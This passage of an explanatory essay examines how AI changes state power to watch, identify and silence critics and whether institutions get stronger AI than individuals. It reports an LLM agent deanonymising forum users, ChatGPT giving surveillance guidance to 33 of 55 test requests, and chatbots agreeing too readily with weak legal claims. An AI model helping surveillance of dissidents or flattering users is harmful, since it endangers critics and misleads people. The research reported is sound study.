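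### Are there good reasons for these powers?

Every state needs some way to cancel an identity or stop a payment. If nobody recorded deaths centrally, thieves could borrow in dead people's names and pensions could continue for decades after the recipient died. A bank that suspects an account is funding terrorism has to freeze it without warning, or the owner will move the money. Sanctions let a country pressure foreign officials without using force. Many people who object to sanctions on judges support them against generals who attack civilians.

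These are good arguments for acting quickly, but they mostly support narrow and temporary measures, such as a bank freezing an account for a few days while a judge looks at the evidence. A false record of death affects a person's work, medical care and savings all at once, whatever the original suspicion was. Schofield and his colleagues proposed marking the 2.7 million records with a special code, which would have required people to visit an office without immediately disrupting their lives. He acknowledged that even this would have put inaccurate information in the records, but the government could have used it to check people's status without declaring them dead.

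The Canadian case is harder to judge because the blockades were hurting Ottawa residents and disrupting trade with the United States. The government argued that the threat of a frozen account persuaded protesters to go home peacefully. A public inquiry concluded in 2023, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal test for an emergency, though the courts have since disagreed. Freezing someone's account is better than beating them, but because it is easy and causes no visible injuries, governments may be tempted to do it sooner and to more people than they would use police force against.

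Nicaragua's government has the weakest case, although it calls the people it expelled traitors and other states do sometimes remove the nationality of people they consider dangerous. JURIST's *UN human rights experts warn of escalation in Nicaragua repression* points out that the UN convention on statelessness, to which Nicaragua is a party, forbids states to take away nationality on political grounds. The United States has a legal argument against the International Criminal Court, because neither it nor Israel is a member. Even if that argument is right, the US sanctions punish judges personally for their rulings and could make other judges more cautious about ruling against a powerful country.

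### Can people escape?

Cash is the simplest protection, because two people can use it without a bank's permission. It works well for food and small debts but is much less useful for rent, wages or a plane ticket, since landlords, employers and airlines often want an electronic payment or an identity document. People also have to withdraw it before the bank freezes their account. And cash depends on the state that issues it. In November 2016, India's government cancelled its two largest denominations overnight. Together they made up 86% of the value of the country's cash. People could deposit the old notes for some weeks, but that meant going back to the banking system.

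Digital currency that people hold themselves is harder to block. The owner needs only a secret key and an internet connection to send bitcoin, and no company has to approve the payment. During the Canadian protests, an Ontario court ordered several companies to freeze donations in digital currency. Nunchuk, which makes software for storing bitcoin, replied that it did not hold its users' keys and so could not freeze their money.

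Bitcoin is hard to spend because few shops or landlords accept it, and most exchanges that turn it into ordinary money check their customers' identities. Its price can also fall by half in a year, and people who lose their key lose access to their money. Digital currencies tied to the dollar hold their value better, but the companies that issue the main ones can freeze them. Bitcoin therefore best protects people who have technical skill, savings and friends who will trade with them.

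Foreign papers offer a more complete escape, because they give a person a legal identity that their own government cannot erase. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Nicaragua 2023* records that other countries offered citizenship to the Nicaraguans who had become stateless, but that many exiles faced language barriers and discrimination that made it hard to work, study or get medical care. The UN experts found that people who had lost their nationality without a court order also lacked evidence to support their claims for protection. A second passport would not have helped Guillou. He was already a citizen of a country that supported his court, but he lost his accounts because the companies that ran them obeyed the United States.

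Leaving the country also does little to protect the relatives and property a person has to leave behind. In February 2024, Nicaraguan police evicted the 93-year-old mother of Rafael Solís, a former Supreme Court judge living in exile in Costa Rica, from her home in Managua. Freedom House's *TNR Watch* (2024) reports that officers had confiscated property from Solís's sister and nephew days earlier.

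## How does AI change the power to watch, identify and silence speakers?

A government has to identify a critic before it can freeze her bank account or cancel her identity papers. This used to take a lot of human work, because somebody had to open her letters, work out who had written an unsigned leaflet and keep a file on her. A government can also leave her alone and publish so much material that few people notice hers. AI makes all of this easier, but it has reduced the work of reading far more than the work of making an arrest.

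### What does it cost to read everything people write?

If each person in a city of one million wrote 5,000 words a day in messages, emails and posts, which is much more than most people write, the city would produce five billion words a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so reading everything would take about 42,000 full-time readers. At $20,000 a year each, their wages would total $840 million a year.

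Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English has about four tokens for every three words, so the city writes some 6.7 billion tokens a day. In 2025, Google and OpenAI each charged $0.10 per million input tokens for small models. At that price, reading everything would cost about $670 a day, or 25 cents per inhabitant per year. Storage, engineers and the model's own output would add to the bill. But even a model priced a hundred times higher would cost about 3% of what the human readers would earn.

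The calculation applies only if the government already has the text. Apps such as Signal and WhatsApp encrypt messages so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them, and cheap AI does not break that encryption. The government would have to seize a phone, install spyware on it or persuade someone in the conversation to inform. Cheap AI therefore adds most to the power of governments that can already collect messages. China's government can, because WeChat, the country's main messaging app, does not encrypt messages this way.

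### What happens when the system flags the wrong people?

If 100 people in a city of about one million were plotting against the government, a system that detected 99% of plotters and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would catch 99 plotters and flag about 10,000 innocent people. If it scanned everyone every day and its mistakes were independent, it would flag 97% of innocent residents at least once within a year. In practice, it would probably keep flagging the same innocent people, such as historians, comedians and political writers.

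A better model could then reread everything written by the flagged people, who are only 1% of the population. Even if it cost a hundred times as much per token, this second check would add just another $670 a day, though it could repeat the first one's mistakes.

False alarms are a much smaller problem for a government that is looking for something common. If 100,000 residents dislike the government and it wants to find them all, the same system would flag 99,000 of them and 9,000 other people. More than nine in ten of those flagged would be real critics, so the errors that can hide a few plotters would give ordinary critics little protection.

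When an AI system flags an innocent person's post, the work this creates for the government depends on how it responds. Hiding the post takes almost no work, and she may never notice. Sending two officers to question her for three hours takes six hours of police time. Questioning 10,000 people this way would take 60,000 hours, or a year's work for 30 officers, and the system could flag another 10,000 people the next day. Using AI to read posts is therefore much more useful for censorship than for arrests, unless the government also finds a way to punish people that takes little labour.

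### How well can AI work out who is speaking?

Deanonymisation, which means linking an account without a real name to the person behind it, is older than language models. In 2008, two computer scientists showed that they could match anonymous Netflix ratings to named people's public film reviews. But methods like theirs needed data in neat tables, and a skilled investigator needed hours to identify someone from ordinary posts.

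*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs) could identify the people behind online accounts. The researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their profiles on the professional network LinkedIn. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent with web search to name each person. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of its guesses were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

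Larger experiments compared language models with a version of the Netflix method. The researchers let each method skip uncertain guesses, and measured how many people it could identify while getting 99% of its guesses right.

| What the method had to match | Number of candidates | Recall with language models | Recall with the older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
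| A Reddit user's posts in different film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| A Reddit user's posts before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | About a third | Close to 0% |

The share of users the models can identify depends heavily on how much those users reveal, which helps explain the low figure for film forums. At 90% precision, the models identified 3.1% of users who had mentioned a single film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Someone who posts for years about her job, her city and her children reveals far more than someone who only lists films.

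These tests probably overstate the danger to careful people, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. Nearly everyone in the Hacker News tests had publicly linked their account to their real name, whereas a dissident would try to leave no such clues. The researchers also tried the agent on interviews with scientists after Anthropic had removed some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who had described their past research, the agent appeared to name nine correctly and two wrongly, and it gave no name for the rest. These scientists had some reason to expect anonymity, but the sample is small and the researchers had to judge the matches themselves.

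Using AI to disguise the style of posts would be a weak defence, because the models identified people mainly by what they said rather than how they said it. A whistleblower could leave out identifying details, but people may not believe her without them.

Governments often have easier ways than AI to identify people at home. Chinese platforms have to check their users' real identities, and courts in democracies can order a company to hand over a customer's details. Deanonymisation by AI adds more to a government's power over people its courts cannot reach, such as exiles who post on foreign platforms. It also lets employers and stalkers identify anonymous speakers, which once required a court order or a good detective.

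Individuals can use similar methods against the state. In 2020, the investigative group Bellingcat and its partners used leaked phone and travel records to name Russian security officers who had followed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny before he was poisoned. But Russia did not prosecute the officers. Bellingcat could only publish their names, whereas a government can arrest the critics it identifies.

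### Does AI surveillance prevent protests?

The best evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studies the use of facial recognition there by combining government purchasing records with 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. It tracks prefectures, administrative areas that usually surround a city, quarter by quarter.

When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, its police bought about 0.20 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. Estimates based only on differences in unrest that were predictable from the weather were larger, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. Weather is useful here because a thunderstorm can keep people at home but is unlikely to affect police budgets except through unrest.

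It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy more AI where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as if AI caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead tested whether weather that favoured unrest had less effect where police already owned more facial recognition. One standard deviation more facial recognition reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, or by about half when police had also bought more cameras. If good weather would normally bring eight extra incidents, it would bring about six with more facial recognition and about four with more cameras as well.

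Two further tests support the idea that surveillance caused the effect. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not have the same effect, so local governments' liking for new technology does not fully explain the results. Cameras without facial recognition had no effect either.

The study still has weaknesses. Police did not receive AI at random, so prefectures that bought more of it may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. The estimate for facial recognition alone just misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level in the simplest analysis, but reaches it after controlling for income, population and government revenue together. The counts of unrest come from news reports, and police may have become better at suppressing those reports as well as the protests. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability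 rests mainly on AI.

The study did find that police departments hired fewer people a year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is modest evidence that AI can reduce the number of people a government needs for repression. Within two years of winning a first police contract that followed unrest, an AI company had produced about 49% more software, including products for private customers, and had become three times as likely to start exporting. Government purchases prompted by unrest may therefore have improved surveillance tools and made them easier for other governments to buy.

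Governments have repressed people without AI. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff, roughly one for every 180 people, and a huge network of informers. Few other countries have been willing to pay for so much surveillance, but AI could make some of it much cheaper. The Stasi's history also shows the limits of surveillance. It knew a great deal about the opposition, but when about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig in October 1989, the security forces let them pass.

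### What have security services asked chatbots to do?

*AI-tocracy* covers a period before chatbots became popular. Since then, the companies that run them have published some evidence of how governments use language models to watch critics. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a social-media monitoring tool and to debug its code. According to Engadget's *OpenAI bans Chinese accounts using ChatGPT to edit code for social media*, the operation seemed particularly interested in calls for protests about human rights in China. The users claimed that their tool had sent real-time reports on protests in the West to Chinese security services, but they had a reason to exaggerate because they were trying to sell it.

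OpenAI banned the accounts but could not switch off the tool, which ran on other companies' models. A press report reposted by the AI Incident Database says the tool used one of Meta's Llama models. These models are open-weight, meaning Meta publishes their parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run them.

A year later, OpenAI banned an account that it linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and it refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The user had also asked it to edit reports on a much wider effort against critics. The broadcaster KEYT reports that this effort appeared to involve hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts. In one case, operators allegedly posed as US immigration officials to warn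 a dissident in the United States that his statements had broken the law. In another, they tried to use forged American court documents to get a dissident's social-media account taken down.

In these cases, Chinese operators were trying to use AI for repression, but people were still doing much of the work. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) quotes an OpenAI investigator who called the operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained". OpenAI sees only what people do with its own products, so its reports cannot show how common such operations are or what security services do with models they run themselves.

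A chatbot can easily refuse a user who says he wants to discredit a politician, but surveillance often consists of more ordinary tasks, such as translating posts or fixing code. OpenAI says in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that much threat activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) tested how the public version of ChatGPT responded to 55 surveillance requests in plain language, and it gave substantive guidance for 33 of them.

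That number is high, but it doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. The requests were meant to show a range of possible answers, each ran only once without extra prompting, and some described systems with lawful uses. Turning useful guidance into a working system would also take much more work. The result still suggests that a chatbot's refusals would do little to stop a determined official, particularly one who could use an open-weight model instead.

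### How do governments block posts and punish speakers?

Older censorship software looks for forbidden words, and people get round it with puns and misspellings. A language model can recognise a complaint about corrupt police even if it contains no forbidden words. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples, compiled so that a language model could pick out sensitive content. The examples included complaints about local corruption and rural poverty, as well as political satire. The leak did not establish who had built the system or how widely it was used, but it shows what automated censors can look for.

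A censor can block a post without knowing who wrote it, but has to identify the writer to punish them. Punishment also usually takes more staff, though some people are easy to punish. In March 2025, US immigration officers arrested Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, after the State Department revoked her visa. She had co-written an article in a student newspaper criticising the university's response to calls to cut its ties with Israel. She spent six weeks in detention before a judge ordered her release.

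The article carried Öztürk's name, so nobody needed AI to link her to it. But press reports that month said the State Department planned to use AI to search student visa holders' social-media accounts for apparent support for Hamas. In a later court case, an immigration official testified that his staff had examined a list of about 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that profiles critics of Israel. A private group had done much of the watching, and the state could then punish the people listed. AI would make it easier for either to compile such a list.

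In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that officials had violated the constitutional right to free speech by targeting noncitizens for their political views. As with the frozen accounts in Canada, the ruling came after the punishment. Revoking a visa takes officials far less work than convicting a citizen of a crime, so foreign students are among the people most affected by cheap surveillance.

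### Do people stop speaking when they know they are being watched?

Surveillance can make people silence themselves, which lawyers call a chilling effect. A government then does not have to punish many of them. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of American internet surveillance. Reading the articles was legal, and nobody had threatened the readers.

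Other evidence suggests that repression and censorship can backfire. In *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (2020), Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel found that Saudis whom the government had imprisoned mostly stopped criticising it online. But their followers did not fall silent, and some called for a change of regime. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that when China suddenly blocked Instagram in 2014, many users installed software to get round the block, which also gave them access to Twitter and Facebook.

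These results may differ because people react against repression they can see. An arrest makes the news, and everyone notices when an app stops working, but Penney's readers had no particular person to support. AI could help a government avoid a backlash by hiding individual posts from most readers while their authors can still see them. If this explanation is right, AI could make censorship more effective even if it didn't make people more afraid, but none of these studies tested AI censorship.

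Self-censorship also hurts the government, because it deprives rulers of information, as Yang's study of Weibo showed. A government may accept that loss if it cares more about keeping protesters from finding one another than about knowing what they think.

### What does it cost to drown a speaker out?

A government can also leave a post online and bury it under other posts. In a 2017 study, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social-media comments a year. Most praised the country or changed the subject instead of arguing with critics, and they often appeared when people might otherwise have organised a protest.

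Government employees wrote most of those comments. At 50 tokens each and $0.40 per million output tokens, a small language model could now write 448 million of them for about $9,000, so writing is no longer the obstacle. But the comments also have to come from accounts that look real, and platforms try to remove fake ones. That may be one reason the operation OpenAI described in 2026 still needed hundreds of people.

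AI may also be able to change minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for hours and could win prizes of up to £1,000. It moved them 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

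The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it could give. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell when claims were false. That would help a government that wants to spread falsehoods, but it could also help its critics.

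The effects mostly faded. Among participants recontacted five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised them by 7 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

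### Who gains from cheap persuasion?

AI could now give a small charity that could never pay for canvassers a better persuader than its richest rival used to employ. Hackenburg and colleagues recognise this possibility, but also that large companies, campaigns and states could benefit most because they can get and use the best systems.

Even with identical AI, the side that reaches more people has an advantage. For example, a government might get five million of a country's ten million voters to talk to its AI, while the opposition reaches 500,000. If each conversation has a lasting effect of 1.9 points, the government shifts average opinion by 0.95 points and the opposition by about 0.1. Both shifts are small, but the government's is ten times as large. The study did not test whether repeated conversations add to the effect.

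People also have to agree to talk. The participants were paid volunteers, and a typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes, much longer than most people will give a stranger's message. Companies with popular chatbots have an easier task because hundreds of millions of people already use those chatbots every week. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such a company could favour one side by deciding which positions its models will argue for. That would give it influence over a public debate even if everyone had equal access to the chatbot.

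AI also helps dissidents. Li Ying, a Chinese artist living in Italy and known online as Teacher Li, became one of the main sources of news about China's 2022 protests by posting videos people sent him. With AI, someone in his position can translate hundreds of messages a day and answer readers in several languages without hiring anyone. This helps most when the dissident is abroad and his audience can reach a platform his government doesn't control.

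It also makes Li a more valuable target. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts, apparently supporting the Chinese government, that asked ChatGPT for information about him and for short comments insulting him. The models refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks. The group could have used an open-weight model for the insults, as the makers of the Peer Review tool reportedly did for surveillance.

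## Do institutions get stronger AI than individuals do?

Li Ying and the people who wanted to insult him could use the same chatbot and download the same open-weight models. But a person and an institution can be very unequal even with the same product. The institution may get new abilities months earlier, or have permission to use functions that ordinary customers can't. It may run thousands of copies while a person runs one, and it may have the data, staff and legal authority to act on the answers.

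### How long do individuals wait?

Anyone with a bank card can use a leading public model on the day it comes out, but they have to wait longer for an open-weight model of similar quality, which no company can take away from them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average between January and May 2026. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was clearly better. When the open model had to score higher, the gap was six months. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the gap has not narrowed overall.

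In June, Dborin (2026) extended the trend in a popular index and projected that the gap between open and closed models would vanish on 3 December (*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*). He doubted the result because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka (2026) used a related index to check how long ago a closed model had first reached each open model's score (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). The leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

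The evidence on computer security is mixed. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI, its American counterpart, tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that AISI also tested, and found it about four months behind on cyber tasks and six months behind overall. But in October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Chinese models, which include many of the best open ones, could fall up to nine months behind. The United States has tightened its controls on chips, and American companies have made it harder for rivals to train on their models' output.

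The true gap is probably larger than these figures. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, and that companies do not always release their best systems. On 30 November, for example, Anthropic said that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to solve some of the maths behind two encryption standards, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*.

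An open-weight model may also be too large to run at home. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 550 gigabytes, while a top consumer graphics card holds about 32. Most people would have to rent a server, which is difficult for someone whose bank account the government has frozen. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware trailed the leading models by a year or less.

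If individuals get the same AI a few months after institutions do, the delay hardly matters to a tenant who wants to understand her lease. It could matter a great deal to a dissident if a security service can use those months to find an unknown flaw in her phone and copy her messages. The service will still have the messages even if she later uses the same AI to fix the flaw.

### Who may use the strongest tools?

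In September 2026, OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies in a trusted-access programme, and that OpenAI declined to name the companies. Some individuals could also take part, if they were responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, one of two tiers for approved defenders that it had announced in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

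According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.2, but with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. To use Mythos, an organisation has to pass Anthropic's checks or be a business customer using its security product. Ordinary subscribers cannot buy it, even though it costs the same as Fable.

The companies have a good reason for these restrictions, because a tool that finds software flaws can help a criminal as easily as a hospital's security team. Restricted access gives the hospital time to fix its systems before criminals have similar AI. It also makes people depend on approved organisations to protect them, including a government that may want to read their messages. In the most extreme case, exclusive access could help a small group seize power, as Forethought warned.

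Open-weight models limit how long a company can keep an ability to itself. AISI points out that once developers publish a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards, and nobody can withdraw the copies. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3, delayed releasing the model's weights to do more safety work. By late October, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

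### How much AI can each side run?

Anthropic has reported running roughly 30,000 AI agents at once on one internal platform. If each agent wrote 50 tokens a second without stopping, it would produce about 4.3 million tokens a day. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so an outside customer would pay about $5.2 million a day to run 30,000 such agents. At that price, a common monthly chatbot fee of $20 would buy less than three hours of one agent. Subscriptions often allow more use than that, but nothing close to 30,000 agents.

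More computation can produce better answers as well as more of them, because a model can reason for longer or try a problem many times. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, ten attempts have a 40% chance of including at least one right answer, and 100 attempts have a 99% chance. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues gave a model 250 attempts at each software repair instead of one, and the share it got right at least once rose from 16% to 56%.

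But somebody has to recognise the right answer. A computer can test a program or check a formal proof, whereas nobody can test a legal strategy before the trial. Choosing the most common answer doesn't always help. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the most common answer in 1,000 attempts will almost always be wrong.

Each further gain also takes more computation. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model raised its score on a set of visual puzzles from about 76% to 88% by using 172 times as much computation. And a weaker model can get stuck. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking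 skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

A large supply of computation is therefore most useful to an institution that can check the results, such as an intelligence agency looking for software flaws. It is also useful to one with many separate jobs. Extra legal work may be wasted on a single eviction, but a landlord with 5,000 tenants can assign a separate agent to each lease.

In spring 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year, 77% more than in 2025. Much of this will pay for data centres used to answer ordinary people's questions, so the total does not measure institutions' advantage over individuals. But this spending means a few companies will decide who gets computation when there is not enough for everyone.

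### Who can act on the answers?

Large companies seem to be adopting AI faster than small ones. In a McKinsey survey published in August 2026, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The US Census Bureau found that about 22% of all American firms used AI, up from 18% eight months earlier. The size of the gap is unclear because the surveys asked different groups different questions, but expanding the use of agents is more demanding than using any AI, which suggests that big firms are ahead. They may not have gained much from AI yet, since the share of McKinsey's respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

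A person can start using a new model the day it comes out, while a bank may first spend months on security reviews and on making the model work with old software. Once the bank is using the model, it has the advantage of more data and control over accounts. It can compare a customer's payments with those of millions of others, while her AI has access only to her own. The bank can also freeze her account if its AI flags her payments as suspicious. She can complain if her AI concludes that the bank made a mistake, but she can't unfreeze the account herself.

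The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, writes that AI is "predominantly used on us, not by us". This is more convincing as a claim about consequences than about how often AI is used. A job applicant can ignore a chatbot's advice about her CV, but not a rejection by an employer's AI. However, more than a billion people now use chatbots every week, so it is hard to believe that AI is used on people more often than by them.

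### Does cheaper AI make people more equal?

AI is getting cheaper for everyone. Claude Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than the weaker Fable 5.1, and open-weight models can cost far less than closed ones. AISI found that, on tasks both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and China's DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. If both sides in a dispute switch to the cheaper model, a side with ten times the budget can still buy ten times as much computation. Lower prices help the poorer side most when a modest amount of AI is enough, as it may be in an ordinary eviction case.

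Early studies of AI at work suggested that it helped weaker workers most. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant let customer-support staff resolve 14% more problems an hour on average. The gain was 34% for new and less skilled staff, and close to zero for the most experienced. In a 2023 study at Boston Consulting Group, consultants who started below average improved by 43% and the others by 17%.

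The pattern did not hold for work that required more judgement. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. Owners who had been doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse, perhaps because they asked it about harder problems.

Newer evidence is also less encouraging for beginners. In *Who Is Using AI to Code?* (2026), Simone Daniotti and colleagues studied programmers' contributions to the code-sharing site GitHub. Less experienced programmers used AI more, but only experienced ones became measurably more productive. In an August 2026 update to their payroll study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimated that young workers' employment in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

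None of these studies compares workers with their employers. If AI lets a beginner do nearly as well as an expert, pay among workers may become more equal. But the employer can also replace the expert more easily, so it has less need to meet either worker's demands. To gain power over the employer, workers would need to use their new skills elsewhere, for example by starting a competing business.

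### Which gaps are narrowing?

The gap between individuals and institutions is narrowing fastest in everyday help. A person who can't afford a lawyer, tutor or translator can now get useful work from a free chatbot, while a company that already employed all three gains less from it. This narrowing does not depend on open-weight models catching up with closed models, and their lag has changed little since 2023.

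The gap between institutions and individuals has widened most clearly in which AI functions they are permitted to use. Until 2026, companies mostly sold their leading models to everyone on similar terms, but they now keep some of the strongest functions for approved customers. The gap in how much AI each can use is probably widening too, because investment is growing much faster than most people's incomes. These two gaps reinforce each other, since an organisation with permission to use AI to look for software flaws can use thousands of agents to find them.

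### Do governments lag behind AI companies?

On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies had studied the discoveries with the companies and saw no immediate, widespread threat. The NSA makes and breaks codes, yet it was learning about weaknesses from private companies. It may have known more than it said, since intelligence agencies keep their own discoveries secret.

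A government can have more power than a company whose AI is stronger. The US government depends on private companies for the most capable models, though it can get early access, as it did with Astra. But the companies need the government's permission to operate, and it can fine them or arrest their managers. Its control over chip exports has reportedly already delayed Z.ai's models.

Most governments are in a weaker position because they don't control any of the leading companies. A foreign company or its home government could refuse them the company's best model, just as it could refuse an individual. They can avoid this by running an open-weight model in their own data centres, where no supplier can change it or switch it off. That model would be several months behind the best closed models, but they could still run far more copies than any of their citizens could.

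## When does AI strengthen individuals and small groups instead?

A government can run far more AI than any of its citizens and still lose track of what millions of them do with theirs. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) treats this as a danger alongside an all-powerful state. The paper starts from the "narrow corridor", the idea of economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that people are free only where the state is strong enough to keep order and protect rights, and society is strong enough to restrain the state. A state that grows too strong becomes a "despotic Leviathan", while one that grows too weak becomes an "absent Leviathan" and people's rights go unenforced.

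### How could AI push a society out of the corridor?

Earlier sections described how AI could lead to despotism through surveillance and the replacement of officials. Bullock and colleagues add that it could let a state enforce every law. Drivers often roll past a stop sign when the junction is empty, and police usually let them. Tesla's driving software learned the habit from human drivers, which led to a recall in 2022 because regulators could see the software doing it. If AI watched every junction, the police could fine every driver who did this, or only those who criticise the government.

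AI could also make the state too weak. The political scientist James C. Scott observed that governments need to see what people do in order to regulate it, which is why they keep registers of births, land and income. AI could help people set up companies, contracts and even false identities faster than officials can examine them. Suppose a tax office can check 100,000 companies a year and AI agents register ten million. Then 99% would go unchecked. The tax office can use AI too, which would start what Bullock and colleagues call a "legibility arms race", but governments often adopt technology slowly. A state that can't collect taxes can't pay for courts and police, and groups that organise themselves with AI may start to ignore it.

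A weak state would hardly be a victory for individuals, because the groups it can't control include large companies and criminal gangs. A shopkeeper who no longer pays tax may have to pay a gang instead, so she gains only if something else protects her. Bullock and colleagues do not estimate how close any country is to either danger, so their framework describes the risks better than it predicts which one will happen.

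### Does AI help people without lawyers?

American court records now include some disputes in which both sides can use AI. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examines more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For two decades, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer, but in the 2025 fiscal year the share was 16.8%. The increase came mainly in fields such as civil rights and consumer credit, where the hardest part is often setting out the facts clearly, and there was almost no increase in patent or securities cases.

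More people are going to court without a lawyer, but they still rarely win. Among cases that ended within 180 days, self-represented people won less than 1% both before and after chatbots became popular. Their outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, while settlements rose from about 20% to 23%. The number of cases also grew, so settlements more than doubled, from roughly 390 a quarter to over 900. The records do not show what those settlements were worth.

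Cases also generate more paperwork than before. In the first 180 days, the average number of entries in the court record rose by 38% in self-represented cases and by 23% in cases with lawyers. Lawyers are probably using AI too, which may be one reason outcomes have changed so little.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found less encouraging results. He used features of the writing to identify complaints that people had probably drafted with AI. These complaints cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of other complaints that people had written without a lawyer or a standard form. A chatbot can easily supply legal language, but a federal complaint also needs specific and plausible facts. AI may also encourage people to bring weak cases, partly by agreeing with them too readily. The comparison doesn't show that AI made any particular case worse, since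 people with weak cases may be more likely to use it.

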